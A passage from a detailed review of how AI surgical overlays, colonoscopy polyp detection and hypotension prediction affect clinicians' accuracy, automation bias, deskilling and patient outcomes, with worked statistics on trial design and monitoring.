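Another possible explanation is that the overlay made certified surgeons less willing to report an injury, perhaps because a neatly coloured pancreas reassured them. On video E, which showed surgery near an uninjured pancreas, 7 of 26 certified surgeons reported an injury without the overlay, compared with 3 of 27 with it. Certified surgeons with the overlay therefore reported fewer injuries on both pancreas videos, although only one showed an injury. In a signal detection analysis of the two videos,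 their ability to tell injury from no injury (d′) barely differed, at about 1.6 without the overlay and 1.8 with it. These are tiny numbers from two different patients, so this explanation is no better proven than distraction.

Evidence from live surgery has not settled whether AI overlays distract surgeons either. *First-in-human evaluation of real-time pixel-level AI-assisted anatomical segmentation in neurosurgery* reports that the overlay did not significantly distract the lead surgeon in six pituitary operations. But the same surgeon led all six operations, and the overlay appeared on a second screen and only when the team pressed a pedal. A display that is always on might have a different effect.

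Researchers could test for distraction by tracking certified surgeons' eyes and adding two groups to the trial. One group would see an accurate outline drawn by hand, and the other would see an equally bright highlight on something irrelevant. If distraction is the cause, certified surgeons should look less at the site of the injury and do worst with the irrelevant highlight.

### What counts as experience

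The certified surgeons were not always better at recognising injuries. On plain video, they recognised the injury in Video A 15% of the time, compared with 27% for non-certified surgeons. Certification is based on how well someone operates, which may have little to do with spotting another surgeon's mistake on a recording.

A surgeon can also count as experienced under one definition but not another. In this trial, 97 surgeons had led at least 30 operations but only 53 were certified, so at least 44 met the first definition but not the second. The researchers used case count in the randomisation but certification in the analysis. The groups happened to contain similar numbers of certified surgeons, but randomising by certification would have guaranteed this.

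Years of practice may be an even weaker guide. In the pituitary study by Khan and colleagues, unassisted trainees with more than three years of training outlined the sella no better than unassisted junior trainees (Dice scores of 71.6% and 72.1%). Neither group had specialised in pituitary surgery. Williams and colleagues grouped neurosurgeons by grade without requiring experience in any subspecialty, so their senior group could have included surgeons who rarely operate on aneurysms.

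Measuring unassisted skill directly avoids these problems, but scores on a short test vary by chance. A surgeon who would score 70% in the long run may score 60% or 80% on 20 frames. If researchers label the lowest scorers "novices", many will improve on the next test without any help. A randomised control group shows how much of the improvement would have happened anyway.

Evaluations need to record familiarity with the device separately from surgical experience. A senior surgeon may be using an overlay for the first time, while a trainee may have learned with one. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a mammography pilot, recorded experience of the task and of AI tools separately, along with how recent each was. A senior radiologist had warned that bad experiences with older detection software could make colleagues distrust a new tool. The injury trial didn't record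 whether surgeons had used the overlay before.

### When the device is wrong

Radiology provides clearer evidence that wrong AI outputs affect novices more than experts. *Augmentation or erosion?* discusses a 2023 mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 12 of 40 suggestions were wrong. The researchers told the radiologists that the suggestions came from an AI.

| Readers | Accuracy with correct suggestions | Accuracy with wrong suggestions | Fall in points |
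|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

The fall was 23.1 points larger in inexperienced readers than in very experienced ones. When the suggestions were correct, the groups scored almost the same, so a trial with very few incorrect suggestions could miss the difference. If readers behaved the same way with a device that was right 95% of the time, inexperienced readers would score about 77% and very experienced ones 80%. With a device that was right 70% of the time, they would score about 62% and 71%.

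These figures compare results after correct suggestions with results after wrong ones. They don't measure the device's effect, because that would require each group's accuracy on the same images without any suggestion.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* makes that comparison for false alarms on brain scans. Inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 scans normal without AI, but 7 of 30 when the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. This agrees with the mammography result, but the study had only nine readers, so one unusually careful expert could have heavily influenced it. The study also doesn't show that experts would notice an aneurysm the AI had missed.

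Wrong advice can affect what novices do even when they interpret an image correctly. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents judged breast images alongside wrong AI risk estimates. In 19.4% of the cases they classified correctly, they still changed the patient's management to follow the AI. A surgical trainee might identify the bile duct correctly and then cut where an AI overlay indicates, so researchers should record both the judgement and the action. The study had no comparable group of specialists, so it can't show whether the effect depends on experience.

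### Recommendations with and without explanations

Two surgical studies appear to disagree about who benefits from AI. Khan and colleagues showed participants an outline of the sella with no explanation, and the least experienced gained most:

| Participants (six per group) | Dice score unassisted | Dice score with AI | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 66.2% | 78.9% | 12.8 |
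| Junior trainees | 72.1% | 80.1% | 8.1 |
| Intermediate trainees | 71.6% | 76.3% | 4.8 |
| Experts | 73.4% | 74.5% | 1.2 |

The paper suggests that the experts gained little either because they were already good or because they trusted the AI less. The first explanation is not very convincing for this score, because students using the AI scored 4.4 points higher than experts using it. The experts could have improved by accepting more of the AI's outline. However, the reference outlines came from the same hospital, and an expert who had a good reason to draw the boundary differently would lose points.

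The average gain also hides harm to some students' drawings. Of their 36 drawings, 24 improved with the AI and 8 got worse. Of the experts' 36, 13 improved and 6 got worse. (The paper separately reports that students changed only 25 drawings and experts 14, so its counts don't fully agree.)

In Williams and colleagues' aneurysm study, the AI's answers did come with an explanation, the map of the image areas that influenced them. Accuracy rose from 77% to 92% among senior neurosurgeons and from 75% to 86% among trainees. Williams and colleagues conclude that the most experienced benefited most. But the ratio of the two groups' odds ratios is 1.9 (95% confidence interval roughly 0.6 to 5.8), so the difference could easily be due to chance. Among anaesthetists, trainees gained more than their seniors (13 points versus 6).

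*A surgical approach to building impactful artificial intelligence* (2025) comments on two surgical studies with different results for novices and experts. It argues that differences in trust and transparency critically shaped the AI's impact. That is plausible, but the sella and aneurysm studies also differed in tasks, devices and participants, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of an explanation. A fair test would show both trainees and specialists the same outputs with and without an explanation.

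*Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* (Khan, Adams and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the groundwork for such a test. It surveyed 47 neurosurgeons using mock-ups of five kinds of explanation on one surgical image. The surgeons preferred displays of the AI's certainty. A map of the areas the AI had focused on did not rank significantly higher than an outline with no explanation. But the survey measured preferences, and surgeons may prefer a display that doesn't help them recognise errors.

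*Calibrating trust in AI-assisted pituitary surgery* comes closer to answering the question about experience. It randomly assigned 70 clinicians to a basic or an enhanced design of the same kind of device and measured both trust and performance. A trial like this can answer the question only if it compares the design's effect in trainees with its effect in specialists.

*Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, a study of spinal scans, found that showing doctors the model's uncertainty raised their trust by 0.6 points on a five-point scale, and residents' trust by 0.9. More trust is useful only if the model's outputs are reliable, and residents may be the least able to judge whether they are. Trust alone would therefore be a poor outcome measure for a trial of clinicians and AI devices as a team.

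### Recruiting and analysing users

A parallel trial with equal numbers of novices and experts needs about four times as many participants to detect an interaction as to detect an average effect of the same size. If each surgeon judges one video and about half answer correctly, the trial needs about 200 surgeons to detect an average effect of 20 points and nearly 800 to detect an interaction of that size.

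Recruiting 800 surgeons is beyond most organisers, but organisers can run a crossover trial with many cases, calculate the effect for each surgeon and compare novices with experts. They should define experience in advance, stratify the randomisation by it, and recruit enough people at every level. Twelve senior neurosurgeons or six pituitary experts are too few, however many images each judges.

The cases also have to be hard enough to leave experts room to improve. Khan and colleagues checked whether each drawing included the centre of the sella. Unaided experts included it in all 36 drawings, so no device could have improved their result. The researchers had also chosen frames for their clarity. A pilot study could identify cases that experts get right perhaps 60% to 80% of the time. These cases will be harder than those on a normal operating list, so the trial should also include ordinary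 cases and report them separately.

Even among users with similar experience, some may gain while others lose. Adjusting for differences between surgeons, as Ishibayashi and colleagues did, makes an average more reliable but doesn't show who benefited. Plotting each surgeon's result can show this, but chance exaggerates the differences between surgeons. Suppose an overlay raises every surgeon's accuracy from 45% to 55%, and each surgeon judges 20 frames with it and 20 without. About a quarter of the surgeons would still appear to do worse with the overlay. With 100 frames in each condition, about 8% would.

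Researchers can estimate how much of the spread is real by subtracting the part due to chance:

real variance = observed variance − variance expected from chance

If the device's measured effects on individual surgeons have a standard deviation of 20 points and chance alone would produce 16, the standard deviation of the true effects is √(20² − 16²) = 12 points. A mixed-effects model makes a similar correction if it lets the effect vary between surgeons.

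### Is a smaller gap the goal?

Many surgeons expect AI to help trainees most. In the survey *Are we developing the right intraoperative AI assistance?*, respondents could choose more than one level of experience at which AI would be most beneficial; 90.6% chose trainees or fellows and 69.8% chose consultants. Helping less experienced surgeons perform better would be valuable because patients rarely choose who operates on them.

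The gap between novices and experts can also shrink because experts get worse. Certified surgeons led non-certified ones by 21 points in recognising the pancreatic injury on plain video, but trailed them by 11 with the overlay. If the changes in both groups were real, the decline among certified surgeons would account for about 14 points of this 32-point shift.

Suppose one device raises novices' accuracy from 60% to 75% and leaves experts' at 85%, while another raises novices' to 78% and lowers experts' to 80%. The second device leaves a gap of 2 points rather than 10, but it produces more correct decisions overall only if novices make more than about 63% of all decisions. A hospital would get more correct decisions by giving the second device only to novices than by giving either device to everyone.

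Trials should report the scores at each level of experience and treat the gap between novices and experts as a secondary result. They should also report novices' scores separately for correct and incorrect device outputs, because a novice who matches an expert only when the device is correct still needs supervision from someone who can recognize its errors.

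## Whether skill lasts when the device is removed

A novice who matches an expert with the overlay on may fall well behind when it is off. Surgeons will sometimes have to work without the overlay, because devices break down, some patients fall outside the device's intended use, and surgeons move to hospitals that don't have it. A clinician who takes over from a failing device also needs enough skill to finish the task.

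### Losing a skill, never acquiring it, and forgetting it

Deskilling happens to clinicians who already had the skill. Trainees face a different risk, that they never acquire the skill because the device was always there. Natali, Marconi and colleagues call this upskilling inhibition in *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (2025). Ordinary forgetting comes from lack of practice, so a surgeon who returns from six months' leave may stitch more slowly whether or not the hospital uses AI.

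Suppose three surgeons each recognise the common bile duct in 60% of unmarked video clips. The first scored 80% before she started using an overlay, the second trained with an overlay and has never scored higher than 60%, and the third has hardly operated for a year. The first needs practice without the overlay, the second needs teaching, and the third mainly needs to operate again, but a single test can't show which of these a surgeon needs.

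When a device takes over a whole action, skill lost through lack of practice is hard to separate from skill lost because of the device. If a robot does all of a surgeon's stitching, the surgeon loses the skill because the robot has taken away the practice. With an overlay, the surgeon still does the same operation, so any loss would have to come from a subtler change, such as searching the image less carefully.

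Nobody appears to have published a study that followed surgeons or anaesthetists through months of real operations with an AI device and then tested them without it. The 22 papers in Natali and colleagues' systematic review of deskilling in medicine are interviews, reviews, essays and opinion pieces. *Augmentation or erosion?*, whose author last searched the literature in August 2026, appraises one skill-retention study, which concerns colonoscopy.

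### Measuring a change in skill

Researchers need to test clinicians without the device at three stages: before they start using it, while they use it in their daily work, and after someone takes it away. The middle tests show whether regular use affects unassisted work, and the last ones show whether any effect persists. A comparison group that never uses the device should take the same tests at the same times. The calculation is called difference-in-differences:

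effect = (exposed group after − exposed group before) − (comparison group after − comparison group before)

These invented scores show the share of unmarked clips that surgeons judged correctly.

| Group | Before | After withdrawal | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts who used the overlay | 80% | 74% | −6 |
| Experts who never used it | 81% | 79% | −2 |
| Trainees who used the overlay | 50% | 62% | +12 |
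| Trainees who never used it | 50% | 70% | +20 |

For the experts, the effect is −6 − (−2) = −4 points. Without the comparison group, researchers would have attributed the whole 6-point drop to the overlay, though the second set of clips may have been harder. For the trainees, the effect is 12 − 20 = −8 points. A before-and-after study would have shown that the trainees improved, but not that they improved less than the comparison group.

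The calculation assumes that both groups would have changed equally if neither had used the device. Random assignment makes this plausible. Where hospitals have already chosen who gets the device, researchers can test everyone twice before it arrives and check that both groups change by about the same amount between tests. Comparing with a second group of the same size also makes the margin of error about 1.4 times as wide.

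### The fall in Polish colonoscopy

The nearest long-term evidence comes from colonoscopy, which takes place outside the operating room. A doctor inspects the bowel with a camera, and AI can draw a box around possible polyps on the live image. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer).

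Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a trial that switched it on or off automatically according to the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the introduction to give staff time to get used to the system.

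Unassisted detection fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex hardly changed the result (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

The patients may have changed as well as the doctors. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. The recorded reasons for the examination also shifted, but the reason was unknown for 37% of the patients examined without AI, so the researchers could adjust for it only roughly.

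Detection with AI during the second period was 25.3%, also lower than the unassisted rate before AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that deskilling may have lowered the control groups' results in earlier randomised trials, making AI look more useful than it is. But if the new patients had fewer adenomas, detection would have fallen both with and without AI.

The fall was also uneven. The rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women endoscopists and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the fourteen men, though the men's change was not statistically significant. The centre with the highest starting rate, 39.7%, fell the most. Groups that start unusually high tend to drop back by chance, and the researchers acknowledge that this could explain the differences between centres.

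A comparison group could have settled much of this. If the rate at clinics without AI had fallen 4 points over the same winter, the estimated effect of AI would have been only −2 points. Even if that rate had not changed, a comparison group of the same size would have widened the confidence interval to run from about −12 points to just above zero.

### The Norwegian trial

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a study, planned in advance, of thirteen endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics. They did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after its removal. Six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The outcome was the share of colonoscopies in which they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

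While in use, the AI raised the inexperienced group's detection rate from 31.9% to 39.5% (odds ratio 1.43, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.84) but made no clear difference to the experienced group. After the AI was removed, neither group's rate differed significantly from its starting rate.

| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues, experienced | Pedersen and colleagues, inexperienced |
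|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as detection | An adenoma or cancer of any size | A polyp of 5 mm or more | A polyp of 5 mm or more |
| When the later unassisted work took place | On AI-free days, between days with AI | After removal of AI | After removal of AI |
| Colonoscopies with AI per endoscopist, in the data | About 39 | About 181 | About 93 |
| Unassisted detection before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
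| Unassisted detection afterwards | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |
| Odds ratio (95% CI) | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |
| Comparison group that never used AI | None | None | None |

The rise in the inexperienced group's detection rate from 31.9% to 36.3% mostly reflects a change in each endoscopist's share of the colonoscopies, rather than learning. Three of the seven, all with below-average detection rates, did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each in the last phase. If every endoscopist had kept exactly their original rate, the group's rate would still have risen to 35.8%. The odds ratio of 1.03 takes these differences into account.

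The trial had less statistical power than its planned size suggests. Pedersen and colleagues calculated that 688 colonoscopies per phase in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 35%. That is about right for both groups pooled, but the chance in one group alone would have been only about 50%. A fall of 6 points, as in Poland, is easier to detect. Ignoring clustering, the chance of detecting a lasting fall of that size was nearly 90% in the experienced group and about 60% in the inexperienced group.

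### What could reconcile them

Pedersen and colleagues favour timing as the explanation. The Polish endoscopists still had AI on other days, so they may have been in the habit of waiting for its boxes, whereas the Norwegians no longer had it at all. Experienced endoscopists did their last-phase colonoscopies on average about four months later than their assisted ones, which may have given them time to recover any lost skill. Comparing the first few weeks after AI is removed with later months would test this.

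The Polish and Norwegian studies also measured different outcomes. If endoscopists who rely on AI overlook mainly tiny growths, the Polish measure would detect this but the Norwegian one would not. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, was almost the same before and after AI was introduced (0.062 and 0.063 per colonoscopy). This is consistent with endoscopists missing mainly tiny growths, but the confidence interval also includes an increase or decrease of nearly half.

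The Norwegians did more of the recorded colonoscopies with AI, so if AI steadily eroded skill, they should have lost more of it than the Polish endoscopists. But the Polish endoscopists also used AI in examinations that the study didn't count, so the true gap in exposure is probably smaller.

Chance may also explain part of the difference. The confidence intervals for the two experienced groups overlap, and a test comparing their odds ratios gives a p-value of about 0.07. The Polish study justifies a controlled trial but can't show how much skill endoscopists lost. Given the Norwegian study, experienced endoscopists are unlikely to have a large, lasting loss of skill at finding bigger polyps, but the study's adjusted confidence interval still allows for a fall of about 5 points.

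Neither study can rule out that trainees learn less with AI. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors did their last unassisted colonoscopies about 17 months after their first, on average, and detected polyps at much the same rate. Similar doctors who never used AI might have improved in that time, but they might equally have stayed level, as trainees' adenoma detection did after their first 300 colonoscopies in research that Pedersen and colleagues cite.

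A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues found that doctors' detection rates without AI did not fall after AI was introduced, and that doctors with high detection rates improved faster. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this a reassuring signal. But doctors may improve over three years for many reasons. A meta-analysis of five randomised trials with 3,158 patients, *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, found that AI helps less experienced doctors while it is on. It names their unaided performance after training as the priority for future research.

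### Guidance that teaches and guidance that assists

The same coloured line on a screen can be used to assist or to teach, so evaluators have to decide which purpose they are testing. A device meant to assist only has to make the operation go better while it is on, but one meant to teach has to leave the trainee more skilled when it is off.

Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, tested a device for teaching trainees to stitch the wound left after removing a kidney tumour, one of the harder steps in robotic kidney surgery. They trained the software on 40 operations by senior surgeons. It drew a red line showing where an expert's instrument would probably go next and a yellow arrow showing the overall direction. The researchers randomly assigned 24 trainees to practise on pig kidneys with or without the line. Each trainee stitched ten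 wounds over seven days, and both groups did the first, fifth and tenth without guidance.

| Unguided result | Guided group, first to tenth wound | Control group, first to tenth wound | Difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stitching time (seconds) | 635 to 310 | 629 to 383 | −78 |
| Technical skill score (6 to 30) | 11.8 to 20.9 | 11.8 to 17.7 | +3.2 |

On the tenth wound, the guided group did significantly better on six of eight measures. The largest gap left in the wound averaged 3.5 mm, compared with 5.3 mm in the control group. The groups did not differ significantly in failed stitching attempts, and neither tore the tissue on the last wound.

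Zhou and colleagues present these results as an answer to worries about deskilling. But the trainees had little skill to lose, so the results are more relevant to whether trainees fail to acquire a skill. The design is good for that question because the control group practised just as much and blinded assessors rated the videos. However, the last test came only two days after the last guided practice, and a pig kidney doesn't bleed or move with the patient's breathing. The trial therefore can't show whether the advantage would last for months or carry over to an operation.

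Trainees in the guided group also gave a relatively low rating when asked whether they had become less dependent on the line. Zhou and colleagues propose fading the guidance as a trainee improves. A further trial could compare constant, fading and no guidance, then test everyone without guidance after six months.

Teaching by voice gave a less clear result in *Real-Time multifaceted artificial intelligence vs In-Person instruction in teaching surgical technical skills* (Yilmaz, Bakhaidar and colleagues, 2024). The researchers randomly assigned 97 medical students to three kinds of teaching on a brain surgery simulator. One group had an AI tutor that measured each student's movements five times a second and gave spoken instructions when they strayed from an expert's for at least a second. A senior neurosurgery trainee taught the second group in person, and the third received feedback only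 between attempts. All the students practised removing a simple tumour five times and then removed a realistic one without help.

On the last practice attempt, with the AI tutor still giving spoken guidance, its students scored 0.27 points higher than the feedback-only group on a scale from −1 (novice) to 1 (expert). On the realistic tumour, without the tutor's guidance, their lead was 0.11 points, and the three groups did not differ significantly. The realistic task was also harder, so removing the tutor may not explain the whole drop in their lead. Still, a trial that measured only the assisted attempts would have overstated what the students could do alone.

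Two blinded surgeons who watched the realistic task rated the AI group higher (4.30 out of 7) than the feedback-only group (3.47) and about the same as the students who had a human instructor (4.11). These ratings deserve some caution because their exact scores agreed barely more than expected by chance. The scores on the −1 to 1 scale have a different weakness, because the AI system that taught one group also calculated them for everyone. The whole session lasted 90 minutes, with no follow-up.

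Hanna, Gad and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction*, pooled four studies with 268 participants. AI tutoring raised experts' ratings by 0.20 points (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.39), but the researchers consider the evidence low-certainty and say the gain may not matter in practice. Students found the AI's teaching harder to follow. The meta-analysis excludes systems that guide surgeons during operations without teaching them, so it provides no evidence about overlays that stay on permanently.

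### How surgeons forget without AI

*Physician Learning and Forgetting* (Fitzgerald, Gupta and Schwab, 2026) shows what researchers can learn about lost skill when they have enough real operations to analyse. It studies US military doctors, whom the military sends on combat deployments almost at random. Deployment interrupts their usual practice for varying lengths of time. If the military had sent mainly its weaker surgeons, poor results afterwards would not be good evidence of forgetting.

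In the first two months after a surgeon returned from deployment, the rate at which patients were readmitted to hospital was 48% higher than before. A normal rate of 5%, for example, would have risen to 7.4%. The rate returned to its earlier level within six months. Some of the rise could be due to the strain of deployment rather than the lack of practice.

Obstetricians took longer to recover. Their caesarean rate stayed high for up to nine months, which Fitzgerald and colleagues interpret as a deeper change in clinical judgement. After an AI device that advises on decisions is removed, a surgeon might soon stitch as well as before but still switch from keyhole to open surgery more readily, so evaluators need to track choices as well as technique.

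The researchers also estimated that doubling a surgeon's recent number of procedures lowers readmissions by 17%. By the same estimate, halving that number would raise readmissions by about 20% (1/0.83 ≈ 1.20). This figure doesn't apply directly to AI devices, because a device usually takes over part of an operation and the surgeon still practises the rest. But the same method would work for devices if hospitals recorded when each surgeon gained or lost access to one.

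Detecting a rise in the readmission rate from 5% to 7.4% with 80% power takes about 1,600 operations in each period, far more than one surgeon does in two months. A single hospital that wants an early warning has to measure something more common than readmission.

### A monitoring scheme hospitals could run

Hospitals can start with the tasks the device takes over and that clinicians would have to do at short notice if it failed.

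| Device | Skill to test | Test without the device |
|---|---|---|
| Anatomy overlay | Finding the duct, artery or ureter and choosing where to cut | New, unmarked video clips |
| Low-blood-pressure warning | Noticing an early fall and working out its cause | Simulated operation with the warning off |
| Closed-loop drug delivery | Adjusting the drug by hand, including after sudden pain | Simulated operation with a manual pump |
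| Robot that performs a subtask | Finishing the subtask from halfway through | Tissue model |

The studies above suggest a rough timetable. Two tests before the device arrives would establish a baseline. A test three months after it arrives would match the period in which the fall in the Polish study appeared, and most departments could manage further tests every six months. A hospital that withdraws the device should test staff within two months and again at six months, because the military surgeons did worst at first and then recovered.

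Scores on short tests vary too much by chance to judge individual surgeons, but they can reveal a change across a department. Suppose each surgeon judges 40 clips per test and would get 80% right in the long run. With 20 surgeons using the device and 20 not using it, the standard error of the difference-in-differences is about 3 percentage points, if true skill changes by similar amounts among surgeons in the same group. The tests could then reliably detect an effect of about 8 points.

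The comparison group disappears once everyone has the device. A hospital network can delay this by introducing the device at one hospital at a time, in random order, and testing staff at all the hospitals from the start. After every hospital has the device, the network can track a skill that the device doesn't assist. If surgeons get worse at finding the artery that the overlay marks but stay as good at judging bleeding, the overlay is a more likely cause than fatigue or a change in staff.

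Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and focused when they work without it. A surgeon who has become careless in ordinary work may still pass a formal test, because surgeons will probably concentrate while being tested. Monitoring therefore also needs to include some real operations without the device, on randomly chosen dates, with experts rating the recorded video.

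van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter that shares the Polish study's title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, recommend auditing performance with and without AI as separate indicators. They also want hospitals to schedule periods of routine work or simulation with the AI off. In their view, a doctor who practises one part of a task less may put the freed attention to good use elsewhere, and this becomes unsafe only if the hospital doesn't preserve the skills needed when the AI fails. An audit can check this claim by measuring the other parts of the task too.

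How much unassisted practice surgeons need to keep their skills is still unknown. Hospitals could randomly assign surgeons to work without the device in either one in ten or one in four of their operations, then compare their unassisted scores a year later. Trainees probably need more unassisted practice, and could learn each step without the overlay before using it.

Switching off a useful device puts some patients at a disadvantage. Suppose an overlay prevents one bile duct injury in every 500 gallbladder removals, and a hospital that does 1,000 a year switches it off for one in ten of them. The hospital should expect one extra injury every five years. Switching it off is justified only if the practice surgeons gain prevents more harm than this when they have no working overlay.

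Most overlays have not yet been shown to benefit patients, so switching them off at random is easier to justify. Budzyń and two co-authors make a similar point about colonoscopy in a reply to van de Sande and other correspondents, noting that several randomised trials found that AI improves detection but many observational studies found no benefit. If good trials later show that an overlay prevents injuries, hospitals should move most unassisted practice to simulation.

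A compromise is to keep the device running but hide its output from the operating surgeon. A second surgeon watches the overlay on another screen and speaks up before any dangerous cut. The patient keeps most of the protection, and the recording shows what the surgeon would have done alone. Knowing that a colleague is watching may make the surgeon more careful or more relaxed, so these cases complement simulation tests but can't replace them.

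## Patient outcomes and reports of harm

Even if a team catches the device's errors, acts in time and keeps its skills, its patients may do no better than before. Researchers therefore also have to measure how the device's output affects patients. Prediction of low blood pressure during anaesthesia is a good example because more than a dozen studies have compared patients treated with and without it, and some also counted complications.

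### From the index to the treatment

Edwards Lifesciences makes software that calculates the Hypotension Prediction Index, a number from 0 to 100, from the shape of the arterial pressure wave. A higher number means a greater risk that mean arterial pressure, the average over each heartbeat, will soon fall below 65 mmHg for at least a minute.

The index predicts a fall in blood pressure but doesn't identify its cause, which determines the right treatment. In *Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery*, Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues (2025) told anaesthetists to act when the index rose above 80, first by checking four other readings. These indicate whether the patient needs fluid, whether fluid would raise the pressure, how strongly the heart is contracting and how constricted the blood vessels are. Depending on the readings, the anaesthetists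 gave 250 ml of fluid, a small dose of ephedrine to raise the pressure, or an infusion of a stronger drug.

A trial like this tests the warning, the extra readings and the treatment rules together. If patients do better, the rules might have helped just as much without the predictive index. *Artificial intelligence-based predictive hemodynamic monitoring in conjunction with goal-directed therapy* describes a German trial designed to separate these effects. It randomly assigned patients to usual care, treatment rules alone, or the same kind of rules guided by the index. Comparing the last two groups isolates what the prediction adds, but with a planned 25 patients per group, the trial could detect only large differences.

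### Time-weighted hypotension

Most of these trials measure how far and for how long the pressure fell, averaged over the operation:

time-weighted hypotension = sum of [(65 − pressure) × minutes at that pressure] / total minutes

The sum includes only the minutes below 65 mmHg. Suppose a patient spends 10 minutes at 60 mmHg and 4 minutes at 55 mmHg during a 200-minute operation. The result is (5 × 10 + 10 × 4) / 200 = 0.45 mmHg.

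Five minutes at 47 mmHg would give the same score, although a fall that deep may be more dangerous. If the operation had lasted 400 minutes with no further low pressure, the score would have halved, even though the patient had the same episodes. Researchers should therefore also report the minutes below 65 mmHg and below lower thresholds.

### Two early trials with opposite results

Wijnberge, Geerts and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of a Machine Learning–Derived Early Warning System for Intraoperative Hypotension*, randomly assigned 68 patients at one Amsterdam hospital to index-guided treatment or standard care. According to the protocol, *The use of a machine-learning algorithm that predicts hypotension during surgery*, control patients had the same monitor, but the researchers covered it. Median time with low blood pressure was 8.0 minutes in the index group and 32.7 minutes in the control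 group, and median time-weighted hypotension was 0.10 mmHg and 0.44 mmHg, respectively. OR Manager's *Effect of AI early warning system for intraoperative hypotension* (2020) notes that episodes of high blood pressure did not increase; an increase would have been a sign of overtreatment.

In the same year, Maheshwari and colleagues published a trial of 214 patients that found no benefit. Its protocol, *Hypotension Prediction Index software for management of hypotension*, specified two hospitals. Every patient had the sensor, but clinicians saw the index for only one group. Median time-weighted hypotension was 0.14 mmHg in both groups.

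How clinicians responded to alarms probably explains part of the difference. Maheshwari and colleagues found that clinicians gave no treatment after about half of the alerts, and suggested that the warnings came too late, the treatment rules were too complicated or clinicians ignored them. The index also had less hypotension to prevent, because patients in their control group had much less of it than Wijnberge and colleagues' control group, and only slightly more than the Amsterdam patients whose anaesthetists used the index.

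When Maheshwari and colleagues looked only at episodes in which clinicians intervened, patients in the index group had less hypotension. This fits the idea that the warning works if someone acts on it. But this comparison wasn't randomised, because clinicians chose when to act and may have skipped the episodes that were hardest to treat.

In *Hypotension prediction index for prevention of intraoperative hypotension*, Lai, Cheng and colleagues (2024) measured how quickly anaesthetists responded to alarms. Those who could see the index gave the first treatment 43 seconds after an alarm, compared with 200 seconds in the control group, where the monitor recorded alarms without showing them. The difference is good evidence that the warning changed what anaesthetists did, since they treated patients in both groups.

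### Less hypotension, but no fewer complications

Pooled results suggest that index-guided care reduces time spent with low blood pressure. *Predictive ability of hypotension prediction index and machine learning methods* combined 12 studies with 1,149 participants and found that hypotension was shorter by 0.70 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.48 to 0.92). Its test for publication bias was positive (p = 0.007), so small studies with disappointing results may be missing and the true effect may be smaller. A 2024 meta-analysis by Pilakouta Depaskouale and colleagues, cited by Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues, found a reduction of 10 minutes (4 to 16).

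Some of the larger reductions come from weaker study designs. In *Acumen hypotension prediction index guidance for prevention and treatment of hypotension*, 406 patients treated with the index averaged 9 minutes of low blood pressure, compared with 25 minutes among earlier patients in a database. The study was not randomised, so changes in anaesthetic practice could account for some of the difference.

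Reducing time spent at low blood pressure matters to patients only if it prevents damage to organs such as the kidneys. *Year in Review 2025* describes a trial by Habicher and colleagues of 150 patients having lung surgery. Patients whose care was guided by the index had fewer and shorter episodes of low blood pressure, but 5 of 75 developed kidney injury, compared with 3 of 71 in the control group. These numbers are too small to show either benefit or harm.

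Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues ran a much larger trial in 27 Spanish hospitals and one in Jordan, all of which already used the index. They randomly assigned 958 patients having major abdominal surgery and analysed the 917 with complete kidney data. The anaesthetists knew each patient's group, but the staff who assessed complications did not.

| Outcome | Index-guided (459 patients) | Usual care (458 patients) | Risk ratio (95% CI) |
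|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate or severe kidney injury within 7 days | 6.1% | 7.0% | 0.89 (0.54 to 1.49) |
| Any complication within 30 days | 31.9% | 29.7% | 1.08 (0.85 to 1.37) |
| Death within 30 days | 1.1% | 0.9% | 1.35 (0.36 to 5.10) |

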